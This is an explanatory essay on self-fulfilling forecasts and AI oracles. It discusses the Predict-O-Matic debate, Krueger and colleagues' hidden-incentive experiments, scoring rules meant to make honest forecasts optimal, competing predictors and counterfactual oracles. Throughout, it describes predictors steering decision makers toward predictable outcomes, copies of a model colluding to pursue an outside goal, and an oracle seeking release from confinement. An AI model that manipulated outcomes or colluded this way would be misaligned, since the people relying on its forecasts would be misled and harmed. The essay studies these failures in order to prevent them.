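These theorems describe where training pushes a model's announcements, but they don't show how a capable model will reason about a question unlike those in its training. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the model might pursue a different objective on such a question. Researchers argued about this in October 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety, in response to a short story by Abram Demski. In the story, the makers of a company's forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic, can't agree on whether it will learn to manipulate the world.

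John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a search by default. The predictor's world model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, which is the predictor itself, but the predictor would treat that machine like any other object. Maxwell called such a predictor a dualist, because nothing in it connects the machine in the model with the process making the predictions. If the predictor did try to simulate the machine in detail, the simulated machine would be simulating another, and so on, until the predictor ran out of computing power or fell back on a rough description.

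Maxwell also argued that a predictor can't use its own answer as evidence while it is still working the answer out. A stock analyst can use a draft in a similar way, by writing a column that calls a company overvalued, realising that publishing it would lower the price, and looking for a column that would stay true once printed. But this search is a second procedure on top of forecasting, and Maxwell saw no reason for ordinary training to produce it.

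Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models. If the data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself, a dualist would store its prediction method twice, once for making forecasts and once in its world model, as part of its description of the machine. A model that used one copy for both would be simpler. Maxwell objected that the data usually contain nothing about the training program, and compared the argument to expecting a compression program to shrink its own source code especially well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that in a system such as GPT-2, an early language model, training produces nearly all of the prediction method, so the method counts towards the model's complexity.

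Hubinger's argument supports self-knowledge better than it supports steering. Shared machinery would reduce the computation a predictor needs to work out its own next announcement. A searching predictor would also have to compare several possible announcements and rank them by the scores they would bring, which a model might not do no matter how well it predicts its own announcements.

Lukas Finnveden argued that training would favour a model that found fixed points over a dualist, because its predictions would come true while the dualist's kept undermining themselves. Maxwell and Finnveden then discovered that they were imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell had in mind training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, while Finnveden had in mind a machine that makes real forecasts and learns from what follows. Finnveden suggested that developers could train a machine on its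 own live forecasts while believing they were training it on fixed past data.

The gradient calculation supports part of each position. Learning from live outcomes leads towards fixed points, as Finnveden expected, but the usual gradient doesn't rank them. Finnveden also proposed a cruder learner that changes itself at random by an amount proportional to its error, which would bias it towards predictable worlds. In the bank example, the expected error (one minus the quadratic score) is 0.48 at the 60% fixed point and 0.18 at the 10% and 90% fixed points. The learner's steps would be nearly three times as large at 60%, so it would tend to stay near 10% or 90%.

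Demski thought the crucial issue was whether a system looks for fixed points explicitly. If it does, something has to select among them, even if only a random draw, and that selection is a "handle" by which the system could optimise the world. A system that doesn't look for fixed points may still end up at one, or it may give inconsistent answers forever. Demski described a person who often asks the system what they will do next, and then tends to do it. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, which makes the next predictions more confident, and the suggestions that work best become habits. The person and the system together reach a fixed point without either having searched for one. A system that predicted this process might skip to the end of it, so that much of the convergence would happen in its own calculations.

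### How a search could arise by accident

Vanessa Kosoy gave a small mathematical example of such drift in the same discussion. A predictor announces either A or B. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it announces B, B always happens. The predictor estimates how often each outcome occurs, without accounting for the effect of its announcements, and draws its next announcement from that estimate, much as a language model draws its next word. Whatever its initial estimate, it ends up always announcing B, because B occasionally happens after it announces A, but A never happens after it announces B.

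If announcing A instead worked 95% of the time and announcing B 99%, the predictor would settle into announcing B five times out of six. A predictor that draws its announcements at random can therefore drift towards the more reliable prophecy without comparing scores. But the drift may be too slow to matter. In Kosoy's original example, a predictor that re-estimates the frequencies from a large new batch each round would halve its share of A announcements in about 69 rounds. One that gives equal weight to its whole history would need about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it had already completed to do the same.

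A feedback loop can also form when people act on only some predictions. Byrnes imagines humans secretly watching a model's predictions about share prices. When it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. The model's pessimistic forecasts fail more often than its optimistic ones, so it gradually stops making them. To fix this, Byrnes proposes giving the model information about what people did with its forecasts, so that it can learn that their purchases caused the rise.

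#### Belief in an accurate predictor

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes ways such a search could arise within a single forecast. Suppose a dualist predictor has noticed that a certain machine's predictions always come true. While forecasting the future, the predictor supposes that the machine will announce X, and works out that this would lead to X′ instead. That contradicts the machine's record, so the predictor keeps revising the supposed announcement until it matches the result, much as the oracles in the LessWrong debate would have revised their drafts. The predictor has then searched for a fixed point just to make its forecast consistent. The machine could be the predictor itself or someone else's machine.

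People can produce the same loop by asking a question repeatedly. If the predictor is given its previous answer and how people responded to it, each new answer is another round of refitting. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could also produce the loop, even if neither has any information about itself.

#### Beam search over whole stories

A beam search builds many candidate texts in parallel and regularly discards the least probable. Maxwell imagines one that keeps a million stories about the future. In each story, an important person consults a trusted forecasting machine, and the machine's answer differs from story to story. In most of them the machine is wrong, which is implausible given its record, so the search drops those stories. It keeps the ones in which the machine's prediction was self-fulfilling.

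A search for the single most probable story also favours predictable futures. Suppose one answer has an 80% chance of being right and 500 equally likely continuations, while another has a 20% chance and only one continuation. Each story with the first answer has a probability of 0.16%, and the one story with the second has a probability of 20%. The search picks the second answer, although the first is four times as likely. In a discussion of an earlier post by Byrnes, a commenter called interstice pointed out that sampling stories at random according to their probability avoids this, since the first answer then appears 80% of the time. Most chatbots write by some form of random sampling, but a developer who added a search for the most coherent long report would reintroduce the bias.

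#### Blaming an announcement for its consequences

That earlier post, *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, concerns an error of reasoning. In Byrnes's example, a system has to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is …", and its operators then feed it journal articles about whatever material it named. It is considering pyrite, whose articles tend to be confusing, and hematite, whose articles are clear. If the system judges each answer by how coherent the whole sequence is, including the articles that would follow, the confusing articles will lower pyrite's score.

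This is a mistake, because the answer "pyrite" would cause the confusing articles to arrive. The system should raise its probability for those articles and leave its probability for pyrite unchanged. Suppose the evidence supports 60% for pyrite and 40% for hematite, and the system multiplies these by 0.2 and 0.8, its plausibility ratings for the articles that would follow each answer. When the results are rescaled to total 100%, pyrite drops to 27%. The system then answers "hematite" partly because of what would happen afterwards, though nobody rewarded it for choosing that way.

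The error favours familiar consequences, which may not be the ones an accuracy score would favour. A forecaster that made this error might avoid announcing a bank run because bank runs are rare, even when the evidence pointed to one.

Interstice doubted that gradient descent would produce manipulation of this kind. If a model predicts a law about potatoes and then reads about a law on corn, training makes "corn" more likely, even if predicting "potatoes" would have made later predictions easier. A strange message designed to make later inputs more predictable would be a bad prediction of the next word, so training would discourage it. Byrnes agreed that training wouldn't reward the manipulation itself, but thought it could be a by-product of habits that training does reward, such as guessing the wider context before predicting the next word. By 2021 Byrnes regarded the error as one of many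 imperfect heuristics, and expected a system to correct it as it learned. That seems reasonable when the system keeps receiving evidence about its mistakes, but less so for rare, influential forecasts, which offer few chances to learn.

### Tests of hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether changing the training method could make a learner start steering while its score stayed the same. The paper defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, and calls an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it.

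The first test is a forecasting problem. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected squared error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the randomness in the first number at the next step. A learner that minimizes only its current error should not make this trade.

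In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learners to value only the current reward, so cooperation is a warning sign, because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

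Learners with ordinary gradient training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate score. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests, because those that happened to improve their own future data did better at the next comparison, and population-based training copied them.

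Failures occurred even when Krueger and colleagues compared learners after every step, so selection over longer periods wasn't the only cause. They suspected that a correlation was also responsible. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. They tested this using Q-learning without an outer loop. The learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. These failures depended on a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the learner one false memory of defecting and being punished. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

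The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that outer-loop selection can increase such influence but doesn't measure how large it is on a real news site.

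The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit of its actions goes to another learner. This reduced the failures in the first two tests to nearly the ordinary level, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented all the Q-learning failures. It didn't reduce the drift in the news simulation, where the copies came to contain different users and a good recommender for one was no longer good for another.

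The study used tiny models and predates today's language models. Williams and colleagues offer related evidence from a larger system, having found manipulation in a language model trained on user feedback. But that model's reward depended explicitly on users' reactions, so the result supports the general point about trial and error more than the specific finding about population-based training.

Context swapping would also be of little use against a searching predictor. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, the learner does worse at one step in order to do better at the next, but by then swapping has moved it elsewhere. The forecaster that announces 67.5% instead of 60% gains on the question it is already answering. If a publisher ran twenty such forecasters in twenty towns and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, this selection would favour exaggeration even if the publisher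 moved every forecaster to a new town each day.

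## Can a different scoring method make honesty the best report?

Ordinary scoring methods reward predictable outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. Someone who keeps using a predictor that searches for the announcement with the best score can look for a method that rewards only accuracy. Researchers have tried steeper scores, penalties for misreporting, scores based on several outcomes together, and competitions between predictors. Some also ask the predictor what would happen under each possible response to the forecast.

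### Steeper scores for yes-or-no questions

For a yes-or-no event, the size of the exaggeration depends on the ratio G′/G″, which is the forecaster's stake in the event divided by how sharply the score penalises misreporting. Theorem 5 of Oesterheld and colleagues uses an exponential score, for which this ratio is equally small everywhere. It comes from

G(p) = e^(Kp)

where the employer chooses the number K. A forecaster who announces p earns e^(Kp) × (1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(Kp) × (1 − Kp) if it doesn't. The stake is therefore Ke^(Kp), the sharpness is K²e^(Kp), and their ratio is 1/K. A score-maximising report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

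p − f(p) = f′(p)/K

If the true probability moves by at most L points for each point the announcement moves, the error is at most L/K. The employer can make this error as small as they like by raising K.

The next table uses the earlier example of a forecaster whose honest announcement is 60% and whose readers respond with a slope of 0.3. The last column compares the penalty for the same small misreport at two true probabilities.

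| Score | Announced | True probability | Cost of a misreport at 75%, relative to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 67.5% | 62.3% | the same |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 64.3% | 61.3% | 148 times |
| Exponential, K = 30 | 61.4% | 60.4% | 3.3 million times |
| Exponential, K = 100 | 60.4% | 60.1% | 5 × 10²¹ times |

The last column shows why the exponential score is impractical. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents for accuracy near another. A model trained on such a score might forecast well near 75% and badly near 25%, because its mistakes near 25% would hardly affect its total score.

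Their Theorem 6 shows that every proper score with small errors has this defect. Suppose a score keeps the error below ε whenever the slope is at most L. Compare the cost of one fixed small misreport at every true probability between a and b. The largest cost is at least

L/(2L + 6) × (3(L + 1)/(L + 3))^((L + 1)(b − a)/(8ε) − 5/2)

times the smallest. This minimum grows exponentially as ε shrinks, but it is a weak bound for moderate errors. With L = 0.3 and true probabilities between 25% and 75%, it rules out nothing if the employer accepts errors of one percentage point. If the employer wants errors below a tenth of a point, the costs must differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

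### Why three outcomes are harder

Theorem 7 rules out arbitrarily small errors when there are three outcomes. The possible forecasts then fill a triangle, and G is a curved surface above it. A contour line on this surface joins forecasts that would earn the same score if they were honest.

If the forecaster moves its announcement along a contour of the score surface, and readers respond in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster's gain is proportional to the steepness of the surface. The penalty for the misreport is proportional to the steepness multiplied by how tightly the contour bends, so a steeper surface raises both the gain and the penalty. Tighter bends would raise only the penalty, but some contour always encloses a circle of fixed size in the middle of the triangle, and where it touches the circle it can't bend more tightly than the circle does.

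The unavoidable error in the proof is small. When influence is weak, it is a straight-line distance of about 0.013L, which for L = 0.3 is like moving about a quarter of a percentage point from one outcome to another. The quadratic score had an average error of 0.100 in the five-outcome simulations, so the theorem doesn't rule out much better scores, though it doesn't provide one. The theorem still applies if the forecast is split into several yes-or-no questions and a single predictor answers them all for a combined score, because the combined score is a proper score for three outcomes.

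### The employer still picks the prophecy

Even a nearly honest predictor may be able to choose between several futures. The exponential score gives honest forecasts a higher reward when the probability is high, so in the bank-run example with K = 30 the newspaper announces 94%, and the run happens with probability 92%. Under the mirror image of the score, which gives a higher reward when the probability is low, the newspaper announces 8%, and the run happens with probability 9%. Both forecasts are accurate to within two points, so by choosing a version of the score, the employer in effect chooses whether the bank survives. That may be acceptable for a bank run, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but in an election no version of the score would be neutral between the candidates.

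A single fixed point doesn't always remove this choice. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper score, some audiences allow only one honest announcement, yet the best-scoring report is almost at the opposite end of the scale. Suppose the event's true probability is 2.4% plus 0.97 times the announcement for announcements up to 80%, and stays at 80% above that. The only exactly honest announcement is 80%, which earns an expected 0.68 under the quadratic score. Announcing 0% earns 0.95, because the event then happens only 2.4% of the time. This forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but announcing it usually prevents an event that would have been likely under the honest forecast.

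### Fines for misreporting

In Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, the employer audits the forecaster and imposes a fine, c, for misreporting. Audits catch large misreports more often than small ones. Suppose an audit catches an exaggeration of x with probability x², and the employer otherwise pays by the Brier score, which ranges from −1 to 0. For the forecaster with the honest announcement of 60%, the best exaggeration is

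x = 0.06/(0.8 + 2c)

Without a fine, the exaggeration is 7.5 percentage points. A fine of 1 reduces it to 2.1 points, and a fine of 10 reduces it to 0.3 points. Chan proves that under a strictly proper score, no fine makes honesty exactly optimal unless the true probability is 0, 50% or 100%. This is because the gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the expected fine is proportional to the square of its size.

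This result depends on small misreports being almost impossible to detect. If an audit caught an exaggeration of x with probability x, any fine above 0.06 would make the honest report the best one in this example.

Chan's own solution is to stop paying for accuracy. The employer pays a fixed salary and keeps the fine, so the forecaster can gain only by making a fine less likely. This could work for a human expert whose documents a court can subpoena. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible to the auditor as an accurate one.

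The auditor also needs to compare the forecast with the right probability. Chan compares the announcement with the probability that would have held if the forecaster had said nothing. In the earlier election example, that probability is 90%, but announcing 90% reduces the candidate's real chance to about 64%. The salaried forecaster would therefore avoid the fine by publishing a number wrong by about 26 points. An auditor who wanted forecasts to be accurate after publication would have to compare each one with the probability that results from announcing it.

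### Scoring several outcomes together

Past outcomes can sometimes take the auditor's place. In their October 2025 paper, Boeken and colleagues propose charging the forecaster only for the divergence, D, and leaving predictability out of the payment. Nobody can observe D directly, but the employer can estimate it if the forecaster makes the same announcement on several similar occasions. Let h be the share of n occasions on which the event happened. The penalty is

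(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the first that comes from chance. For two occasions, with outcomes y₁ and y₂ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the formula reduces to

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

If the two outcomes are independent, the average of this penalty is exactly (p − f(p))². In the usual example, announcing 60% gives an average penalty of zero, and announcing 67.5% gives 0.0028. In the bank-run example, the newspaper would earn the same on average by announcing 10%, 60% or 90%, so the payment no longer gives it a reason to prefer any of these futures. The search still has to publish one of them, and which one depends on arbitrary details of its design.

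The same calculation works for three or more outcomes if the employer adds up the penalties for each. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, which concerns scores that use a single outcome.

Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If panic spreads from one bank to another, the average penalty also includes the covariance of the two outcomes, which measures how much they move together. If both banks always fail or survive together, y₁ equals y₂ and the penalty becomes (p − y)², the ordinary Brier penalty, which fully restores the reward for predictability. The method therefore suits forecasts about many separate patients or customers better than a forecast about a single election or financial crisis.

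### A forecast for each possible response

Another approach is to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the forecast. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% leads to a risk of 20% and any other forecast leads to a risk of 90%. A searching predictor announces exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care, and leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying.

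The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. The accurate answers are 20% and 90%, whatever the doctors then do. Boeken and colleagues call this kind of target *forecast-invariant*, meaning that once people have chosen their response, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. They prove that if an employer knows only which factors influence which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the target is forecast-invariant.

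The condition is hard to meet. If a gloomy forecast also discourages the nurses, "with extra care" covers different situations, and the risk with extra care again depends on the forecast.

Conditional forecasts can be correct in two senses. They are observationally correct if they are right about every response that might occur, and counterfactually correct if they are right about the responses that won't occur. The employer can check only observational correctness against outcomes, and a searching predictor can exploit this. Suppose the doctor picks whichever option has the lower forecast risk.

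| Forecast risk with care | Forecast risk without care | Doctor's choice | Actual risk | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Extra care | 20% | 0.68 |
| 95% | 90% | No extra care | 90% | 0.82 |

As in the earlier example of the manager with two actions, the predictor gains by making the more predictable option look better.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score can make honesty the best report if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A score is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves it unchanged, so it can't reward survival more than death. Hudson values this property because the employer doesn't have to specify how good every possible outcome is. Boeken and colleagues extend the result to people who respond to forecasts in other ways. Even when every response always has some chance of occurring, an ordinary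 score can favour a false forecast about a response that people choose.

### Choosing at random

In 2011, Chen and colleagues found a solution for decision makers who are willing to take every option with some probability. Boeken and colleagues describe the method as dividing the ordinary score by the probability of the option taken. An option with a 1% chance counts a hundred times as much when it comes up, which exactly compensates for its rarity. On average, the forecaster's payment is

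S(p₁, q₁) + S(p₂, q₂) + …

with one term for each option, where pₐ is the forecast for option a and qₐ the true probability. The probabilities of choosing the options have cancelled out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose the doctor takes the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Without the division, an honest report scores 0.68 on average and the lie scores 0.81, so randomising alone doesn't make honesty the best report. With the division, the honest report scores 1.50 and the lie scores 0.375.

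The drawback is that some patients get the worse option. Among 1,000 patients of this type, ten would go without extra care and about seven more would die as a result. The doctor could reduce the chance of withholding care from 1% to 0.1%, but each such case would then count a thousand times in the score, and the unit would need far more patients to learn whether a forecaster was any good. Hudson adds that people often can't state the exact probabilities with which they choose, and can't credibly promise to take a disastrous option even once in a million decisions.

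### Paying for good results

Oesterheld and Conitzer gave up symmetry in 2020 and proposed scoring the forecaster by the decision maker's success. If the hospital gives one point for each patient who survives, the honest pair of forecasts earns 0.8 on average and the lie earns 0.1. But this method doesn't reward accurate numbers, because forecasts of 50% with care and 60% without would lead to the same treatment and the same score.

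Boeken and colleagues add an accuracy bonus that is too small to change which option is best for the forecaster. If the employer knows that any two options differ by more than Δ in expected success, the forecaster can receive

success + Δ × accuracy score

with success and accuracy both measured from 0 to 1. In the hospital, the options differ by 0.7, so the employer could use Δ = 0.5. The forecaster then does best by getting extra care chosen and reporting its risk accurately. Its forecast for the rejected option can still be wrong, as long as the option stays rejected.

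This works well if the employer can measure success and is confident about the size of the gap. But it turns the predictor into a system that pursues a goal. Hudson warns that an outcome might also change the decision maker's values or their ability to report them. If a hospital paid a predictor based on recorded survival, it would reward forecasts that led doctors to transfer dying patients elsewhere, unless the records included deaths after transfer.

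### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's *joint scoring rules* keep the symmetry and avoid random treatment by using at least two predictors. Each one earns its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With two predictors, the predictability of the outcome, G, contributes equally to both scores and cancels:

first predictor's payment = D(q, p₂) − D(q, p₁)

A predictor earns a positive amount only if its forecast is closer to the truth than its rival's. Making the outcome easier or harder to predict affects both predictors equally.

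In the simplest version, the doctor judges each treatment by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both predictors are honest, each earns zero. If only the first falsely forecasts a 95% risk of death with extra care, the doctor relies on the second's forecast of 20% and gives the care. The first predictor then loses 1.125 points and the second gains 1.125. If both give the false forecast, the doctor withholds the care and both earn zero, but either could gain 1.125 by switching to the honest forecast. A predictor also can't gain by exaggerating the benefits of the worse option, because the doctor would choose that option and the outcome would show the error.

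Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best option and all the predictors are honest about it. An equilibrium here is a set of forecasts in which no single predictor could do better by changing its own forecast. The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the decision maker sticks to the announced rule. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scores only this zero-sum kind can work, and infers that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

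If its rival is honest and the target is forecast-invariant, a predictor can't score above zero, however people respond. Honesty is therefore a best reply even when the response comes from thousands of depositors rather than a single doctor. The role of the doctor's rule is to exclude equilibria in which both predictors are wrong.

#### Other ways to choose

A doctor with two conflicting forecasts may want to average them instead of ignoring the gloomier one. With two predictors, this also works for a decision maker with ordinary preferences about risk. With three or more, it can fail, because one honest predictor may be unable to move the average enough for the doctor to choose the best option. Hudson shows that the result holds again if predictors can form coalitions, since the others can then correct a false forecast together and share the gain. It also holds if the doctor picks one predictor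 at random and follows its advice.

None of these rules strictly rewards honesty about options that the doctor never takes. Another rule does, by always choosing an option on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. But real forecasts nearly always differ slightly, so a doctor who followed this rule would choose more or less at random. The doctor can instead randomise only among options they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, which, unlike Chen and colleagues' method, never requires a disastrous choice. Under further conditions on how the doctor chooses, this also gives predictors a strict reason to be honest about all of those options.

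#### How finely must the employer divide the options?

Competition removes the reward for predictability, but it doesn't always stop a predictor from making its own forecast come true. Suppose the employer asks two predictors for an ordinary forecast, publishes only the first one's answer, and compares it with the second one's sealed answer. The honest forecast is 60%, and readers respond with a slope of 0.6, meaning that each point added to the announcement raises the event's probability by 0.6 points. If the second predictor writes 60% and the first announces 100%, the probability becomes 84%, so the first wins with an error of 16 points against the second's 24. In this example, such steering wins whenever the slope is above one half.

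Conditional forecasts prevent this only if the options capture everything that the forecast can influence. Hudson gives the example of someone deciding where to have lunch. If the options are restaurants, a predictor can still influence what the person orders, perhaps by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal, so that they choose something cheap. Making each dish a separate option reduces the predictor's influence but requires many more forecasts.

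Hudson reduces this work by repeatedly dividing the options into two groups and asking what would happen if the final choice came from each group. A thousand options need about ten comparisons, and a million need about twenty. A shorter method first asks a separate predictor which option the person will choose, then compares that option with all the others as a group. With either method, the employer must still think of the options that matter.

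### Training predictors to compete

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose actions with good forecasts. Hudson included the effect of each forecast on the decision in the training calculation to make steering as easy as possible to learn.

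Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at about that point. The worse the forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained by keeping the decision maker from choosing that action, so the distortion was self-reinforcing.

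Hudson then made the predictor compete with another version of itself. This was either a frozen copy that gave identical forecasts or a version that differed slightly because some of its connections were randomly switched off. Under both methods, accuracy rose across all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving. The differences from training without competition were statistically significant.

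Subtracting a frozen copy's score from the predictor's works because a change in the outcome affects both scores equally. The subtraction cancels the gradient term that rewards steering the outcome and leaves only the term that rewards accuracy. Competition with a frozen copy therefore has the same effect as a stop-gradient, even though the calculation includes the decision maker's response.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competing with a frozen copy removed the steering about as well as ordinary training in which forecasts had no influence. Competing with the slightly different version removed it faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains when the decision maker takes the action on which the two versions disagree. The findings changed little when Hudson used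 the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or first trained the networks on historical data.

These experiments show that gradient training can reach the honest equilibrium in a small world where the list of actions is complete. The networks didn't search over their announcements when making a forecast, so the experiments don't test how a capable predictor that does search would behave under the same scoring method.

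#### Unequal knowledge

The cancellation depends on the rivals being equally well informed. Suppose the hospital averages two forecasts, and the second predictor knows nothing and always answers 50%. Its quadratic score is always 0.50, so subtracting it doesn't change the first predictor's incentives. If the first predictor is honest, the doctor gives the extra care and the predictor earns 0.18. If it claims a 95% risk with care and 90% without, the averages are 72.5% and 70%, so the doctor withholds the care and the predictor earns 0.32. The lie gains 0.14 points, the same as without a rival.

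More generally, a predictor gains by steering decisions towards options that it understands and its rival doesn't, which may be neither the best nor the most predictable. A predictor that could do more than forecast would also have an incentive to cause events that its rival hadn't foreseen.

Judging each option by its most favourable forecast also exposes the doctor to the optimizer's curse. When forecasts contain errors, the doctor would tend to favour the treatments the predictors are least certain about, even if both predictors are honest.

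#### Collusion

Using two copies of one model as the predictors makes their knowledge nearly equal, but it weakens the assumption that each treats the other's forecast as fixed. If each copy expects the other to announce whatever it announces, both expect to score zero for any forecast, true or false, because one predictor's gain is always the other's loss. Lying together wouldn't raise their scores, but if they had any other goal, such as getting a particular treatment chosen, they could lie to pursue it without lowering their scores. A single predictor under an ordinary accuracy score would at least lose points for a false forecast about the treatment that the doctor chose.

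A third predictor with a different design and training could raise its score by contradicting the two copies, if the doctor's rule gives its forecast enough weight. Hudson's result about coalitions relies on the same incentive, since it assumes that predictors join together to raise their scores. It gives no protection if all the predictors put a shared outside goal ahead of their scores.

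## Does predicting an unread answer remove the incentive?

Unlike competing predictors, which are scored after people have read their forecasts, a *counterfactual oracle* is scored only when nobody has read its answer, so the answer's effect on readers can't raise the score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which also contains the earlier example of company profits, presents the design under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

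### Grading only the hidden answers

The design relies on a random *erasure event*, which hides an answer from everyone. With an erasure probability of 1%, it works as follows.

```
the oracle gives its answer, p
1% of the time (erasure):
    hide p from everyone
    wait for the outcome
    an automatic system scores p against the outcome
99% of the time:
    give the oracle a reward of 0 and shut it down
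    show p to the readers
```

The oracle answers before the draw. If people will read the answer, the oracle's reward is fixed before they see it, so persuading someone to release the oracle earns it no extra reward.

Write ε for the probability of an erasure and q₀ for the probability of the event when nobody reads the answer. The expected reward for announcing p is

ε × S(p, q₀) + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε × S(p, q₀)

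The outcome map f doesn't appear, because nobody reads a hidden answer and responds to it. Since S is a proper scoring rule, the best announcement is q₀, and multiplying every score by ε doesn't change which announcement scores highest.

Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 20% if the newspaper prints no forecast. The next table compares the average quadratic scores of three announcements.

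| Announcement | Graded after people read it | Graded when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.844 | 0.622 |
| 20% | 0.730 | 0.680 |
| 100% | 0.892 | −0.600 |

A searching predictor graded in the usual way announces that a run is certain. If it is graded only when its answer is hidden, it simulates the same world for every candidate answer, so it needs only one simulation and announces a 20% chance of a run. The design also works with trial-and-error training, which would otherwise reward steering. The slope of the expected reward is ε × G″(p) × (q₀ − p), with no second term for the readers' response.

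*Causal influence diagrams* show which variables affect which others and where a system's reward comes from. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy. The answer still affects the first copy, but no path leads from the first copy to the reward.

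This argument assumes the oracle can't predict the draw. If it knew that people would read a particular answer, anything it said would earn zero, so nothing would reward accuracy. Answers must also be hidden reliably, especially when erasures are rare. Suppose a fault makes the grader score one in a thousand of the answers that people have read. People would then have read about 9% of all graded answers, and the oracle's best announcement about the bank would move from 20% to about 17.5%.

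The grader must also be able to check the answer when it is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone will test the treatment even if its answer is erased.

An oracle can also name the most likely outcome and give its probability. Under the ordinary quadratic score, however, it could score perfectly by naming an impossible outcome and giving it 0%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require G, the average score of an honest forecast, to rise with the probability of the named outcome. For example, if G(q) = q², a certain outcome earns 1 and an impossible one earns 0.

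### The same design as ordinary training

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) answered that a system trained only to predict its next observation would be enough. When an erasure is going to happen, the system receives a special message, e, after its past observations, and it learns to predict what follows e. To get a forecast that they will read, people have the system predict as if it had received e.

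The necessary condition is that, once e has appeared, the next observation has the same probabilities whatever the system predicts:

P(next observation | history, e, p) = P(next observation | history, e, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′. Armstrong suggests comparing the predictions with and without e to estimate how much an answer might manipulate people. This measure has a weakness when there are several fixed points. In the bank example, the prediction with e is 20%. Without e, a consistent prediction could be 10% or 90%, so the gap could be 10 points or 70, depending on which fixed point the system happened to find.

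Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in machine learning terms. An erasure means that the developers have selected that question for training. They record the correct answer without letting the oracle's answer affect it, and they keep training while the system is in use so that the oracle can adapt as the world changes.

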